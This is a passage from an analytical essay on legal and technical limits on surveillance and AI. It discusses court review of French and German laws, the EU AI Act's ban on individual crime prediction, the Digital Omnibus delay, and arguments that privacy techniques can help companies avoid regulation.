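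French legislators can ask for a ruling before a law takes effect, and the ruling on the Olympic cameras took a month. The German ruling came more than four years after Hesse passed its law. Early review is much better for the people affected, because nobody has analysed their data yet. But judges who rule early have to rely on the text of the law, so in 2023 the French judges could not know how often the software would make errors such as mistaking a fountain for a fire.

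### A ban with narrow edges

A ban does not let the people who run a system weigh its benefits against its harms. Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned several uses of AI, including some predictions that a particular person will commit a crime. Nobody may sell, put into service or use a system for this purpose if the prediction is based *solely* on profiling the person or assessing their personality. Profiling here means automatically evaluating someone from their personal data. The law's preamble lists nationality, place of birth, number of children, debts and type of car among the characteristics that cannot justify such a prediction on their own.

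The ban does not apply to systems that help a person judge whether someone was involved in a crime, provided that judgement already rests on objective, verifiable facts. If a witness saw a man leave a burning shop, detectives may use AI to help assess whether he started the fire, but they could not have used it beforehand to pick him out by his age, address and debts.

The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. If a police force added other evidence to a profile, the system would generally count as "high-risk" instead of forbidden. High-risk systems are legal if they meet requirements such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Predictions about places are also mostly outside the ban, so a map like PredPol's would usually remain legal. The list of chronic offenders in Los Angeles might also have fallen outside the ban, because analysts chose the people and the points partly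 reflected past arrests. It's harder to say how the ban would apply to Chicago's list, because a model calculated the scores automatically but used arrests, which a police force might describe as verifiable facts about crime.

These limits have a reasonable purpose, since a total ban on assessing individual risk could stop a probation officer from using a well-tested questionnaire. But they also let lawyers argue for years about which systems the ban covers.

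Fines for breaking the ban became available only in August 2025, six months after it took effect. Many member states also missed a deadline that month to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each state decides whether regulators may fine its public bodies. The user of crime prediction is normally a police force, which might therefore face an order to stop but no fine.

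### Whether restored limits last

Legislators can later change even a binding limit. On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law that it said would simplify rules and help European companies compete. One part would delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The rules for systems such as those that assess a person's risk of offending were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed delaying them until technical standards were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest.

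The Commission had a practical reason for the delay. The standards that companies were supposed to use to show they were following the law were late, and making companies comply without them could have been expensive and might have achieved little. But the ban on crime prediction doesn't cover a system that adds one verifiable fact to a profile, and the delay would leave such a system exempt from most of the Act's other requirements until the high-risk rules apply.

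The Omnibus also proposed changes to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The Commission wanted to clarify that information is not personal data for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another organisation could. It also wanted to confirm that companies can rely on their "legitimate interest" to train AI on personal data, subject to safeguards and a right to object. Companies would not need to ask for consent first, so people who objected would have to find out about the training and refuse it.

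A sunset clause makes supporters of a power return to the legislature to defend it, whereas a Commission proposal to loosen a protection leaves the protection's defenders to find the votes, and they may already have moved on to other campaigns. In 2024, an ordinary amending law removed Singapore's limits on police use of contact-tracing data, three years after a very public argument. France loosened its limits on camera software through a large security bill, and according to La Quadrature du Net, much of the public attention went to the bill's penalties for unlicensed raves.

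Legislators need to be able to correct bad rules, including rules that protect privacy badly. In a fair process, they would explain what has changed since they adopted the limit. The delay in the technical standards counts as such a change because nobody had planned for it, but a general wish for simpler rules does not, since legislators knew when they passed the AI Act that complying with it would cost money.

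### When a protective technique weakens the law

A company can also change what the law requires of it by redesigning its technology. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that techniques for protecting privacy or making AI safe can serve this purpose too. They build on work by the legal scholar Tim Wu, who described in 2003 how file-sharing programs were designed to make copyright law harder to enforce. Wu distinguished avoiding an existing law from getting legislators to change it.

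Their clearest example of avoidance is a 2018 deal in which Google and Mastercard combined data on online advertising with data on shop purchases. The companies used private set intersection, a method that lets two organisations find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. Suppose 1,000 people saw an advertisement for shoes and 5,000 bought shoes that week. The companies could learn that 40 people did both without seeing each other's full lists. Google said that the encryption prevented it and its partners from seeing each other's personally identifiable information.

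That protects people, since a Google employee could not look through someone's card payments. But privacy laws generally apply to personal data, and companies can argue that encrypted data is no longer personal. If regulators accept this, the companies may not need consent to connect what people see online with what they buy in a shop. The companies learn which advertisements make people spend money without seeing the shoppers' names. The Omnibus's definition of personal data could strengthen the argument that data falls outside the law when the company holding it can't identify anyone.

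Yew and Judge make a similar argument about federated learning, which trains a model on people's own devices and sends back only the results. When the EU was drafting the AI Act, Google told it that this technique could make it impossible to show regulators the training data, because the company would not have it. The law's requirement to inspect datasets did conflict with the technique's protection of users. But a company also benefits from choosing a design that nobody can inspect, for example if someone wants to know whether it trained on copyrighted work.

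Their examples of changing the law come from AI safety, where companies test their models for dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards if a model reaches a certain level. Yew and Judge argue that such tests can make self-regulation look scientific and draw attention away from binding rules. They quote Amodei, who wrote in 2024 that the newness of testing as a science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". As described earlier, he called for binding rules two years later, but that doesn't show what other companies meant by the argument.

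Yew and Judge do not claim that these techniques fail to protect people, and they say their analysis doesn't depend on that claim. This is a weakness as well as a strength. They can show that a company had a financial reason to encrypt messages, since it no longer has to answer costly requests for their contents. But a person whose messages stay private gains the same protection whatever the company's motive. Regulators need to know what a technique prevents, as well as whose costs it reduces, to decide whether to welcome it.

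Technical limits can also be harder to break than promises. The lawyer Lawrence Lessig made this point in 1999 with the phrase "code is law", meaning that software's design controls what people can do with it. Singapore's promise about contact-tracing data failed because another law already let the police demand the data, whereas the operators of decentralised apps had no list of contacts to hand over.

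Regulators can distinguish these cases by asking whether a technique prevents the harmful use or only changes how the law classifies the data. The decentralised apps prevented the harmful use. Private set intersection prevented companies from looking through each other's records but made it possible to measure how advertising changes what people buy. A regulator could therefore welcome the technique and still require consent for the advertising.

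The people in charge can replace technical limits, just as they can replace laws. A company can update its app to change what it collects, and a government can launch a new system with a central database. But neither can recover data that the old design never stored. A well-designed app therefore still protects its former users after everyone has deleted it, whereas a law stops protecting people when it expires.

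### Who can use each device

The devices differ most in who has to act before anything happens.

| Device | Who has to act | When it takes effect | How the sponsor can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Nobody | On the expiry date | Renew the power, perhaps more than once |
| Approval before purchase | The agency, by declaring the technology | Before use, if the agency declares it | Define it narrowly, or use someone else's equipment |
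| Court review before a law takes effect | In France, usually a group of legislators | Within about a month | Pass a revised law |
| Court review afterwards | Someone the law affects | Often after several years | Rewrite the law to meet the court's conditions |
| Ban | A regulator or a court | From the start date, if someone enforces it | Fit the system into an exception, or amend the ban |
| Technical limit | The designer | At launch | Build a new system |

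Sunset clauses look strongest in this comparison because they need no plaintiff, regulator or whistleblower, but a legislative majority can renew the power, and the power's sponsor often has that majority. France's government lost its power over the cameras in 2025 through a procedural mistake and regained it the next year. Courts are harder for a government to control because it can't simply outvote them, but people have to know about the surveillance before they can challenge it. The approval ordinances apply earlier than court challenges but rely on the agency to report itself.

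Legislators could strengthen a sunset clause by letting a power continue only after they have received an independent evaluation, and by defining failure in advance. In 2023, for example, France's Parliament could have required the software to stop detecting any type of event for which more than half of its alerts were false. Its detection of fires and falls would then have had to meet a clear standard before anyone discussed another extension. A later Parliament could repeal such a rule, but it would have to do so openly, with the failed result in front of it. From the law Parliament passed in 2026, La Quadrature du Net could not even tell whether the committee that criticised the software would be reappointed.
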